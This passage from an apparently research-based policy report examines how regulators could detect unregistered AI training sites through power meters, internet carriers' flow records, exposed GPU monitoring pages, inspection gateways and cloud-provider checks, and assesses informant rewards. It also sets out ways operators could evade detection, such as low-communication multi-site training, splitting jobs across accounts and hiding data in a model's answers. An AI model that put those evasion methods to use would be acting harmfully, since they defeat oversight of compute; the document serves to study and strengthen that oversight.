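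Meters at substations would cover many buildings at once, though each site's signal would be a smaller part of the total. In the simulations, the test still detected every run when the main training job drew only 20% of the AI power behind the meter and smaller AI jobs drew the rest. If the test also worked when factories and homes drew the rest, a single meter could detect the middle site on a line carrying 10 megawatts.

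## What internet carriers could see of a training run

An investigator must find a building before metering its power. Internet carriers, the companies that move traffic for others, already connect to almost every building, and their equipment can log who exchanges data with whom. How much those logs could help detect training depends mainly on whether it takes place in one building or several.

### A run inside one building

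A large training run produces enormous amounts of traffic, but nearly all of it stays inside the building. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide it among many chips, which exchange results at every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that no step can finish until every chip has done its part, and that without careful design the chips spend more time communicating than computing.

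The traffic between servers during a training run has a recognisable pattern, but it travels on the operator's own cables, so no carrier handles it. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) measured this traffic on a test network during the training of an image-recognition model. It came in bursts, with peaks more than 60 times the average even over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds.

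The middle example site, with 2,000 H100s, shows how little data has to enter or leave the building. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so the site's 100-day run could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 16 trillion tokens. The table assumes four bytes of text per token and two bytes per parameter.

| What crosses the boundary | Rough volume | What it resembles |
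| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 65 terabytes | A company moving its archive |
| Software | Tens of gigabytes | Routine updates |
| Remote administration | Very little | Any company's IT support |
| Finished weights | 140 gigabytes, once | One or two large video-game downloads |

If the training data arrived evenly over the 100 days, it would average about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites figures that put the average US home download speed at 310 Mbit/s. So a building that uses as much electricity as a large hospital could train a model using an ordinary home connection. People could also carry the data in and the weights out on a few hard disks, and the carrier would see neither.

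Remote administration is no more distinctive. Meta's training run for its Llama 3.1 405B model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, from which Rahman calculates a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the middle site would have about one failure a day. To a carrier, an engineer logging in once a day to restart a server would look like routine administration at any other company.

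The traffic could change after training if the operator offered the model to the public from the same building. The carrier might then see connections from many customers at all hours, but by then the operator would already have the trained weights.

### Several sites training together

An actor who spreads the chips over several buildings has to send some of the heavy traffic between the buildings. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After each step, every site calculates how it would change each parameter. The sites average these changes and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical.

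For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one such exchange is 140 gigabytes. The traffic each site sends is then:

**average traffic in bits per second = bytes per exchange × 8 ÷ seconds between exchanges**

If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, each site sends 112 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). That is about 2,000 times the average US home upload speed of 57 Mbit/s. A customer who sent that much day and night would need special high-capacity connections, and the carrier would certainly notice.

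*Low-communication training* greatly reduces this traffic by having the sites exchange updates rarely:

1. All the sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends the total change it has made to every parameter.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared copy and start again.

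The update contains one number per parameter, whether it covers one step or 500. Exchanging updates every 500 steps therefore cuts the traffic 500-fold, to about 0.2 Gbit/s. The method works because the copies start each round identical and don't drift far apart, so the average of their changes still improves the model. Longer rounds let the copies drift further, which makes the average less useful.

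Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews the evidence. Arthur Douillard and colleagues demonstrated the DiLoCo method in 2023 and found only a small loss of performance with up to 500 training steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one to eight does about as much harm as cutting the training compute by a third.

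A more recent experiment had a larger loss of quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a training run across three supercomputers. Communication overhead was only 6% when the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, but the resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. The experiment tested a single small model, so the gap may be different for larger ones.

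Developers can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them. The table shows both techniques applied to the 70-billion-parameter model. Its last row uses the 146-fold compression from Covenant-72B, the public run described below. That ratio is relative to four bytes per parameter.

| Sites exchange updates | Time between exchanges | Average sent by each site |
| --- | --- | --- |
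| Every step | 10 seconds | 112 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps | 5 minutes | 3.7 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 0.22 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 5 minutes | 0.05 Gbit/s |

Each site also has to receive updates. The amount depends on whether one computer averages the updates first or each site downloads every other site's updates.

### The largest public run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of about 17 per round. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

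Rahman describes the run as the largest published one based on DiLoCo and puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the draft treaty's limit for new training, and the middle site could do the same amount in a week. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests.

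Two other projects have claimed the record on the basis of model size:

- Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run with 100 billion parameters that stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that is about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total.
- 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. A parameter count alone doesn't show how much training the model received.

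The participants in Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, needed about 8 minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of training, though its model was a seventh of the size. A carrier looking for long transfers would find Covenant-72B's method harder to spot.

It is less clear how much data each participant in Covenant-72B received. Lidin and colleagues assume a download limit of 500 Mbit/s, at which a participant could receive at most 4.4 gigabytes in 70 seconds. But the compression ratio implies that each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading updates from as many as 19 other participants would require up to about 38 gigabytes. Averaged over a whole round, these two totals are about 28 Mbit/s and 240 Mbit/s. The lower rate is similar to one or two high-quality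 video streams, while the higher one would use most of an average US home connection.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train models over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year by the end of 2025, but the largest such project had still used only about a thousandth as much as the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI thinks these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Gathering chips is less of an obstacle for an actor who buys them and installs them in several buildings, because that actor doesn't have to recruit strangers. The actor may also break a rule long before reaching the scale of the leading companies.

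### What a carrier could look for

A *flow record* is a network operator's log of who sent how much data to whom and when, without the content. *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) defines a flow as a sequence of packets (small units of data) that travel between two endpoints and share certain attributes. These attributes usually include the two internet addresses and the type of connection. Most routers can produce flow records, in formats such as Cisco's NetFlow or the open standard IPFIX.

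A carrier could search these records for customers who send or receive an unusual amount of data, or for bursts of traffic that repeat at regular intervals. It could also look across customers for bursts that occur at several sites at the same time.

Coincidence, when connections burst at the same time, is potentially the most informative sign. If a run's connections burst for 70 seconds in every 21-minute round, as in Covenant-72B, an unrelated but equally active connection would have about a 5.5% chance of being mid-burst at any given moment. If its timing were random, the chance of ten matches in a row would be 0.055^10, or about 2.5 in 10 trillion. Even comparing all of the roughly 500 billion pairs among a million connections would probably produce no accidental match.

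Real traffic isn't random, however. Thousands of unrelated connections can burst together every night because many companies schedule backups for the same hour and software companies send updates to all their customers at once. An analyst could exclude common schedules such as hourly backups, but would still need to know a lot about ordinary traffic. Training sites also don't always have to transmit at the same moment, because some methods let slow or faulty machines send results late.

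Participants in Covenant-72B, a public training run, uploaded their updates to online storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and downloaded the others' updates from there. A carrier would have seen each participant exchanging data with Cloudflare, which serves many other customers, rather than with the other participants. Cloudflare could have seen more by checking its logs for accounts that kept fetching the same files.

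Orion-100B's developers divided the model itself among sites, so the sites had to pass small pieces of data to each other throughout each training phase, which averaged about 100 minutes. The sites then spent about 22 minutes combining their updates. A search for short bursts after long quiet periods could miss this run.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains how to train software to recognise types of encrypted traffic from flow records. It also warns about flawed tests that overstate a classifier's performance and about errors in traffic measurement. For example, a carrier that logs only a sample of packets may miss short transfers. A classifier would also need examples of multi-site training to learn from, and few such runs exist.

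A lot of innocent traffic would look similar. Companies copy databases between data centres, film studios send large video files, and shops upload security footage day and night. Some of the closest matches would be lawful training runs, such as the one across three supercomputers. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes training models over the public internet on idle chips at many institutions. Carriers couldn't distinguish such a project from an illegal one using flow records alone, but they might with a list of registered sites.

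As with the search for buildings, most alarms would be false because the targets are rare. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to 10 million connections, would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

### Why Rahman rates carrier monitoring "very low"

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the effectiveness of carrier monitoring as "very low" against both states and other actors, and recommends against it. His main reasons are that most internet traffic is encrypted, so a carrier can see only its volume and route, and that the volumes are unremarkable. He calculates that each site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP could need less than 40 Mbit/s. He adds that an operator with spare capacity could change the pattern of the traffic without slowing the training.

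More broadly, Rahman used a simulator and found that developers could exceed every compute threshold in current law by splitting training among sites that are each too small to require registration under existing proposals. This is a gap in the registration rule of the draft treaty, which Rahman's own institute published.

The finding depends on extrapolating the simulator's efficiency estimates, which come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies training together. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain, particularly above 10^26 FLOP. He also estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mbit/s connections would cost about three times as much as one in a single place. Such a run would need more chips, which would give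 a registry more chances to notice a diversion.

Comparing the traffic with home internet speeds understates how unusual it would be at a home address. A connection's speed is a maximum, and most households come near it only briefly. A site that used 40 Mbit/s around the clock would transfer about 430 gigabytes a day, or 13 terabytes a month. A carrier could easily pick out a household with that much traffic.

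But an actor is unlikely to put the chips in an ordinary home, because even the smallest example site draws as much power as 13 US homes. A commercial building is more likely, and 430 gigabytes a day from one could be backups or security footage. Rahman's pessimism therefore seems justified for a search of all connections, at least when the sites use low-communication training. If they exchanged full updates at every step, each would send more than 100 Gbit/s, and a carrier could find them by volume alone.

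The "very low" rating is a judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Rahman didn't test a detector on carrier records, and he says more research is needed to determine whether any traffic-based method is feasible.

### Flow records for a site already under suspicion

Flow records are more useful once an investigator has a particular building in mind. If a tip or an electricity record leads to a warehouse, the investigator has to explain only one customer's traffic instead of sorting through that of millions, and can ask the customer what the traffic was for.

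The records would list the internet addresses that exchanged data with the warehouse, and some of these might belong to other sites. The records could also help date the run. A large download followed by months of regular exchanges and then a large upload would fit the arrival of training data, the training, and the transfer of the weights out of the warehouse.

Flow records might also help show that chips in different buildings are working together, which the draft treaty requires before counting them as one cluster. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger operation. If two buildings both have unexplained power loads and their traffic bursts coincide for weeks, that would be reasonably good evidence of a connection. It wouldn't prove that they were training a model, because two data centres that copy each other's databases could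 produce the same pattern.

Even a mediocre traffic test could narrow a list of suspected sites. The hypothetical building search left about 205 flagged buildings, four or five of them hidden AI sites. If a traffic test then flagged half the hidden sites and 5% of the ordinary buildings, about 12 buildings would remain, including two hidden sites. The test would miss the other two or three hidden sites, so investigators should use it to decide where to look first and not to rule buildings out.

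Carrier records would help mainly with runs spread over several sites. If all the chips are in one warehouse, the records may show only a modest internet connection, which would be odd for a commercial cloud data centre but normal for a cold store. The carrier must also have kept the records for long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days, an investigator who arrives at the end of a 100-day run will have no record of the first 70 days.

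Nobody appears to have published a field test of using flow records to detect AI training, whether by searching a whole network or by checking a known site. The closest evidence comes from inside data centres. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from indicators that included power consumption and network bandwidth. The cloud providers were cooperating, though, and accuracy fell when developers spread training across several providers. A cloud provider's records also don't cover chips in somebody else's warehouse. The tests by Kimpson and colleagues and by Rahman and Tajdari used power and chip readings, not carrier records.

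Researchers could test the idea on a lawful multi-site run. The run's operators could share their schedule with a referee, while analysts try to identify the participating sites using only the carriers' flow records. The analysts could then repeat the test knowing one site's address, to measure how much a lead helps.

Intelligence agencies may be able to do more than carriers. Scher and Thiergart point out that states already intercept communications and could target AI developers, data centres and chip producers. An agency that reads a message about a hidden site doesn't need to recognise the site's traffic. Baker and colleagues include such interception in one of their six layers of verification but say its effectiveness is unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies achieve by combining methods.

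### The cost of collecting everyone's records

Searching for unknown sites would require carriers to keep and analyse records about millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. Flow records don't contain messages, but they may show that someone contacts a cancer clinic every week, or that a civil servant exchanged files with a newspaper the night before it published a leak. Rahman rates the burden of carrier monitoring on uninvolved people as "medium", higher than for any of the measures he recommends.

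Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale AI computing and using technology that protects confidential data. The first safeguard is hard to apply to a general search of flow records, because the carrier doesn't know in advance which customers are running AI chips and would have to examine every customer's traffic to find them.

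A government could also use records collected to find hidden AI sites for other purposes, such as tracing a journalist's sources, and hackers who broke into the database could do the same. Companies might object too, because the timing and size of their transfers can reveal which suppliers they use or when they are about to launch a product.

The law may rule out a general search in some places. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU countries could not make carriers keep everyone's traffic data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such an order for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. To use that exception, a government would have to show that hidden AI training was such a threat.

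A request for one suspect's records is much easier to justify. Investigators can tell a judge which building they suspect, why, and which months of records they need. They can also ask the carrier to preserve those records immediately, so that it doesn't delete them while the judge considers the request.

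## Internet scans and monitoring at registered sites

Some network monitoring can be done without the carriers' help. Anyone can scan the public internet for servers that reveal which chips they contain. Inspectors can put taps on the cables of a registered data centre, and cloud companies can check the jobs that customers run on rented chips.

### Servers that disclose their own chips

Companies monitor their GPUs to find any that are idle, overheating or producing errors. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter reads data from the GPUs in a server and puts it on a plain web page, where the company's monitoring software collects it. The page lists each GPU's exact model, temperature, power draw, memory use and utilisation. The sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM-Exporter*, the tool's instructions, also includes a GPU's unique ID. Nvidia intended the page for a company's own network, but some owners leave it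 open to the internet.

Michael Katchinskiy and his team at Lava, an Israeli security firm, ran four internet scans for open pages between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations, according to Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. None of the servers required a password. The GPUs ranged from gaming cards to H100s and B300s.

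Lava published its findings about China on 22 October. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports 4,724 GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 374 were from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, including 32 B300s, which need a US licence for export to China. About 86% of the Blackwell GPUs were in groups of eight, as in a typical AI server.

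The model name alone is often weak evidence of how the owner got a GPU. The Chinese addresses also had 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which the United States has restricted only since 2023, so some owners may have bought theirs lawfully before then. Another 160 were RTX 4090Ds, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

The total for China is uncertain. Markovic's article, published two weeks earlier, gives 1,967 GPUs, less than half the later figure, and neither account explains the difference. The larger number doesn't seem to fit the original scans. Together with the 5,274 GPUs that Markovic reports in the United States and the 2,054 in Romania, it would make about 12,000, leaving almost none for the rest of the world. Lava may have included later scans or counted the GPUs differently.

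### Following up an exposed server

Lava warned that an internet address does not prove where a server is. Owners can route traffic through a computer in another country, so a server that appears to be in China may be somewhere else. Lava also said its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred".

Press coverage added claims to Lava's findings. Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, linked the B300s to the network of China Telecom, a carrier that Lava's post doesn't name. Carriers assign addresses to their customers, so this doesn't show that China Telecom owned the servers. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, calls the chips illegal, which Lava had not established. Nvidia did not deny the findings, but told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was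 "a nonfactor".

Unlike a registry, a scan can give investigators a lead on hardware that nobody declared at the scanned address. A domestic government could order the carrier to name the customer at that address. If a chip registry recorded the same unique IDs that the monitoring page displays, officials could also look up each GPU's last declared owner and find where the chip left the declared chain of sales.

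They would still have to inspect the machine. The page carries no signature from the chip, so a server could return invented data.

The 32 B300s are equivalent to roughly 70 H100s, at about 2.2 H100s each. If they were working together, they would be more than four times the size at which the draft treaty requires registration. At 40% utilisation, they would need nearly 14 months to reach the treaty's limit for new training, 10^24 FLOP. The published findings do not show that the chips were in one place or training a model.

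Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were doing no work when scanned. Investigators can't tell from one reading whether a GPU is unused or waiting for its next job, but they could if they checked the same page every day for several weeks. Steady heavy use on many servers would be worth following up.

### Which operators a scan misses

A scan misses any server that is kept off the internet or whose operator has closed the page to outsiders. Lava's 12,000 GPUs equal about 0.06% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, and the real coverage is lower because many of the 12,000 are gaming cards. The 32 B300s amount to about 0.01% of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. A scan that finds nothing in a country is therefore almost no evidence that the country has no unregistered sites.

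The method depends on mistakes, which are common even among companies with nothing to hide. Lava found 71 servers with open DCGM Exporter pages at Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all of them. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's chief technology officer, Yakir Kadkoda, says customers often don't know what they are exposing.

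A larger site has more chances to make such a mistake. The middle example site, with 2,000 H100s, would have 250 servers of eight GPUs. If each server had an independent 0.1% chance of being open, the chance of finding at least one would be 22%. But servers in one building often share a firewall, which blocks outside connections, so they may all be open or all be hidden.

Future scans may find less. Lava also discovered that outsiders could crash the monitoring tool by sending it many requests at once, and Nvidia published a security bulletin about the flaw in July. Lava now advises operators to let only authorised systems reach their monitoring pages, which is good for security but means that scans will not detect operators who follow the advice.

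### A gateway that fingerprints the traffic

Inspectors at a registered site can install *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable, so they don't have to wait for a mistake. But that traffic contains customers' questions, trade secrets and perhaps the model's weights, which operators don't want to give to foreign inspectors.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that gives the inspector only hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. If the operator later substituted different data, the inspector would notice because the hash wouldn't match.

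The gateway covers the links between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues would usually place it just inside the building, after the operator's equipment has removed the encryption used on the internet. It then works as follows:

1. The gateway cleans each packet. It overwrites technical fields that could carry a hidden message and sends packets on at fixed times, so that the gaps between them can't carry one either.
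2. It computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends only that hash to the inspector.
3. The operator stores the original contents.
4. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The operator has to send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same hash. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data.

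Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. For the overwritten fields, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

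An inspector could still work out the contents of short messages from their hashes. If each hash covered a single token of a chatbot's answer, the inspector could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

The inspector needs to check only a small sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same calculation as for a chip audit.

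Storage also looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data from a site with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, the same number of chips as the largest example site, would take about €22.5 million of hard drives. They consider this a pessimistic upper limit, and it is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gbit/s, more than 2,500 times as much. But most of the parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses similar taps to record trades, and other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that handle 100 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

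### Data hidden in a model's answers

The design's main weakness is that a dishonest operator could hide secret messages in the answers a model gives its users. Repeating the model's work on other hardware can produce slightly different results, so the inspector has to accept small deviations. The operator could encode a message by choosing among the answers the inspector would accept.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would total 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. An operator who signalled by faking hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day.

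A hidden channel of 40 Mbit/s could be enough for training spread over several sites, because Rahman calculated that each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP could need less than that. In principle, a registered site could hide its training updates in its answers to customers. But the 40 Mbit/s figure assumes that all 200,000 GPUs are answering requests, which leaves none for training. A site that used half of them for secret training would have a hidden channel of about 20 Mbit/s. The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming into the building, so a partner elsewhere could send updates in more easily than the site could send them out.

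Developers could close most of this gap by making a model's work exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which reportedly does this with little loss of speed. An inspector could then reject any answer that differed from the one produced when the work was repeated.

### What a tap could reveal about another site

Cankaya and colleagues say that preventing undeclared computing is outside the scope of their work. A tap at a registered site can still help in the search for an unregistered one, because it can show that a training run did not take place at the registered site.

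Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a company has trained a forbidden model, but not where. If the company's registered sites have passed their audits, and their declared work used nearly all their computing capacity, they had little capacity left for the forbidden run. Investigators can then concentrate on rented chips and hidden buildings. This works less well if a site claims that half its chips were idle, because the gateway records what crossed the site's boundary, not what the chips were doing. A fast power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues tested could help check that claim.

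A tap could also expose a registered site that was secretly training with an unregistered one. The two sites would have to exchange updates, and the operator would have no declared work to explain them. But the updates could be a small share of the site's traffic. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, sending an update every 500 steps would use an average of 0.22 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a busy site with 100,000 GPUs sends out about 320 Gbit/s, so the updates would make up only 0.07% of its outgoing traffic.

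If every hash covered the same amount of data, an inspector would need about 4,300 random challenges for a 95% chance of hitting an update. The number rises to about 19,000 with the compressed updates in the earlier table (sent every 30 steps at 0.05 Gbit/s). Both numbers of challenges are feasible if the secure facility can repeat the work automatically.

A failed challenge wouldn't reveal the partner's location to the inspector. The hashes cover the packets' contents but not their addresses, so investigators would have to get the address from the operator's logs or the carrier's flow records. People could also carry the updates between buildings on hard disks. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building against this but don't say how.

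Scher and Thiergart considered a simpler alternative, using network equipment to cap how fast a cluster can send data. A cap below 100 Gbit/s would stop two sites from exchanging a full update every 10 seconds. But a cap low enough to stop low-communication training would also stop a large data centre from serving its customers.

If an unregistered site never exchanges data with a registered one, a network tap at the registered site cannot detect it.

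### Splitting a job among cloud accounts

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the machines. A customer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold can divide one large job among several accounts or cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studies this practice and calls it *compute structuring*, after the way money launderers split large payments into small ones.

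If three unconnected cloud companies each rented 700 H100s to the same customer, each company would see a customer below the roughly 750-chip threshold in the US export rule. Together, they would supply slightly more computing power than the middle example site has.

Seferis and Fist describe three forms of structuring and propose a check for each:

| Form | What the customer does | Proposed check |
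| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs in sequence | Passes partly trained weights from one short job to the next | Add up the operations in successive jobs |
| Jobs in parallel | Runs parts of the training at the same time and exchanges updates | Add up jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data |
| Disguise | Makes training resemble other work | Measure quantities that a disguise can't reduce |

The procedure has two steps. The cloud company first compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and data speed between machines. It classifies a job as training if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds all three limits, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold so that the parts of a divided job still exceed it. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as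 California's, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

The company then adds up the customer's suspicious jobs, whether they ran in sequence or in parallel. It refers the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years.

They argue that a customer trying to disguise training can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make training look like a chatbot service, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations the training needs. A large job is therefore hard to disguise as a small one. But the cloud company can't tell from the number of operations whether a large job is training or a weather simulation, so somebody has to inspect both.

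### How strong the case for detection is

Seferis and Fist tested none of this. They ran no experiment and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. Their conclusion that detection is probably feasible follows from assumptions about the cloud industry:

- fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model
- these companies check their customers' identities
- they share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator
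- customers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Sharing reports is the hardest step, because competing companies and governments have to cooperate. Seferis and Fist consider this mainly a political problem and say that companies already collect most of the necessary data. But their procedure adds up each customer's jobs, so it also depends on recognising when several accounts belong to the same customer, which is harder if the customer rents through front companies.

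The speed limit may be too high for the middle example site. Seferis and Fist would set it so that a customer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the limit would be roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A customer who rented 2,000 H100s could finish a 100-day run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP without exceeding either the speed limit or the legal threshold.

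Regulators could use the EU threshold of 10^25 instead, which would lower the speed limit to between 200 and 270 H100s. Far more companies rent that many chips. Seferis and Fist accept a high rate of false alarms partly because so few companies can afford to train a leading model, and that justification weakens as the limit falls.

They say their method would fail if parallel training needed almost no communication. They doubted that low-communication training would work for leading models because the experiments they cite used models of at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, has since weakened that argument.

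The effect depends on how much data the jobs can exchange before a cloud company adds them together. Seferis and Fist suggest setting this limit by multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates and reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. In a 100-day run of the 70-billion-parameter model, each site would send about 120 petabytes if it sent an update after every 10-second step. A limit 1,000 times lower would be 120 terabytes. The table compares that limit with two kinds of low-communication training from the previous section.

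| Updates | Sent by each site in 100 days | Above a 120-terabyte limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 500 steps | 240 terabytes | Yes |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 55 terabytes | No |

A limit of 12 terabytes would catch both, but it would also catch customers who back up large archives. The cloud company could rule out some of those customers by also looking for regular exchanges, which Seferis and Fist expect from training.

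A cloud company might also notice a training run that is only partly on its own machines. If an actor trains a model on rented chips together with chips in a hidden warehouse, the cloud company would see a job that looks like training and keeps exchanging data with an outside address. Seferis and Fist would treat any such job as suspicious, because a normal training run has little reason to exchange data externally. The cloud company can normally see the outside address, so investigators could ask the carrier which building it belongs to. An actor with enough chips in the warehouse doesn't need to rent any, so it won't appear in a cloud company's records.

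## Informants, money trails and inspections

An actor who keeps a site out of every registry and off the internet still depends on other people. Suppliers sell the chips, contractors install the power supply and cooling, engineers replace failed servers, and banks handle the payments. Any of them may notice something odd and report it.

The more people know about a site, the likelier a report becomes. Suppose each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of reporting the site within a year:

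**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If *p* is 2%, a site known to five people has a 10% chance of being reported. With 20 people the chance is 33%, and with 100 it is 87%. The smallest example site has only two servers, so one or two people could run it. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Rahman expects informants to be most useful against training spread over many sites, because the actor needs staff to buy, install and maintain equipment at each one.

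The 2% is only an illustration, and people who work together don't decide independently. They may share a loyalty or fear the same boss. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Many of those involved also won't know that they have seen anything illegal. An electrician who installs a 2-megawatt supply may not know that the building will hold AI chips, or that the owner has to declare them.

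### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people who report violations. An informant receives 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty and is legally protected against retaliation. The programme has recovered billions of dollars, and Rahman describes it as the model for AI enforcement.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar programme for violations of US export controls. Under the version that the Senate passed (congress.wiki, 2026), informants could receive 10% to 30% of the fine that the government collects. But a front company may have no money left to pay a fine, so an informant could receive nothing even after leading agents to a warehouse full of chips.

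People who are not US citizens could also claim awards, which matters because smuggled chips often pass through several countries. They could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the government could require their names before paying. An employer who retaliated might have to reinstate the informant and pay double the lost wages. The informant would have to seek that remedy in a US court, so it would probably be of little help to a warehouse worker in Shenzhen.

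The bill would generally bar compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the people best placed to notice diversion, from claiming awards for what they learn in their jobs. They could still claim one if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since they reported the problem internally. The middle example site, with 2,000 H100s, finishes its training run in 100 days, which is shorter than that wait.

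The government's deadline is also long compared with a training run. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. If an installer reported the middle site on the first day of training and the department took all 60 days, the site would have performed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by then, four times the draft treaty's limit for new training.

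The programme would cover only export-control violations, not an American company hiding lawfully bought chips from a future US registry. Rahman therefore proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the Act by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the Act unanimously in May, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, an announcement by its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds. CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no action after 21 May, with a House vote still to come.

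The Act had probably not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) names four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pressing in November, and the Act is not among them. The measures described on 3 December in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) do not include rewards for informants. A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

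### Following purchases and payments

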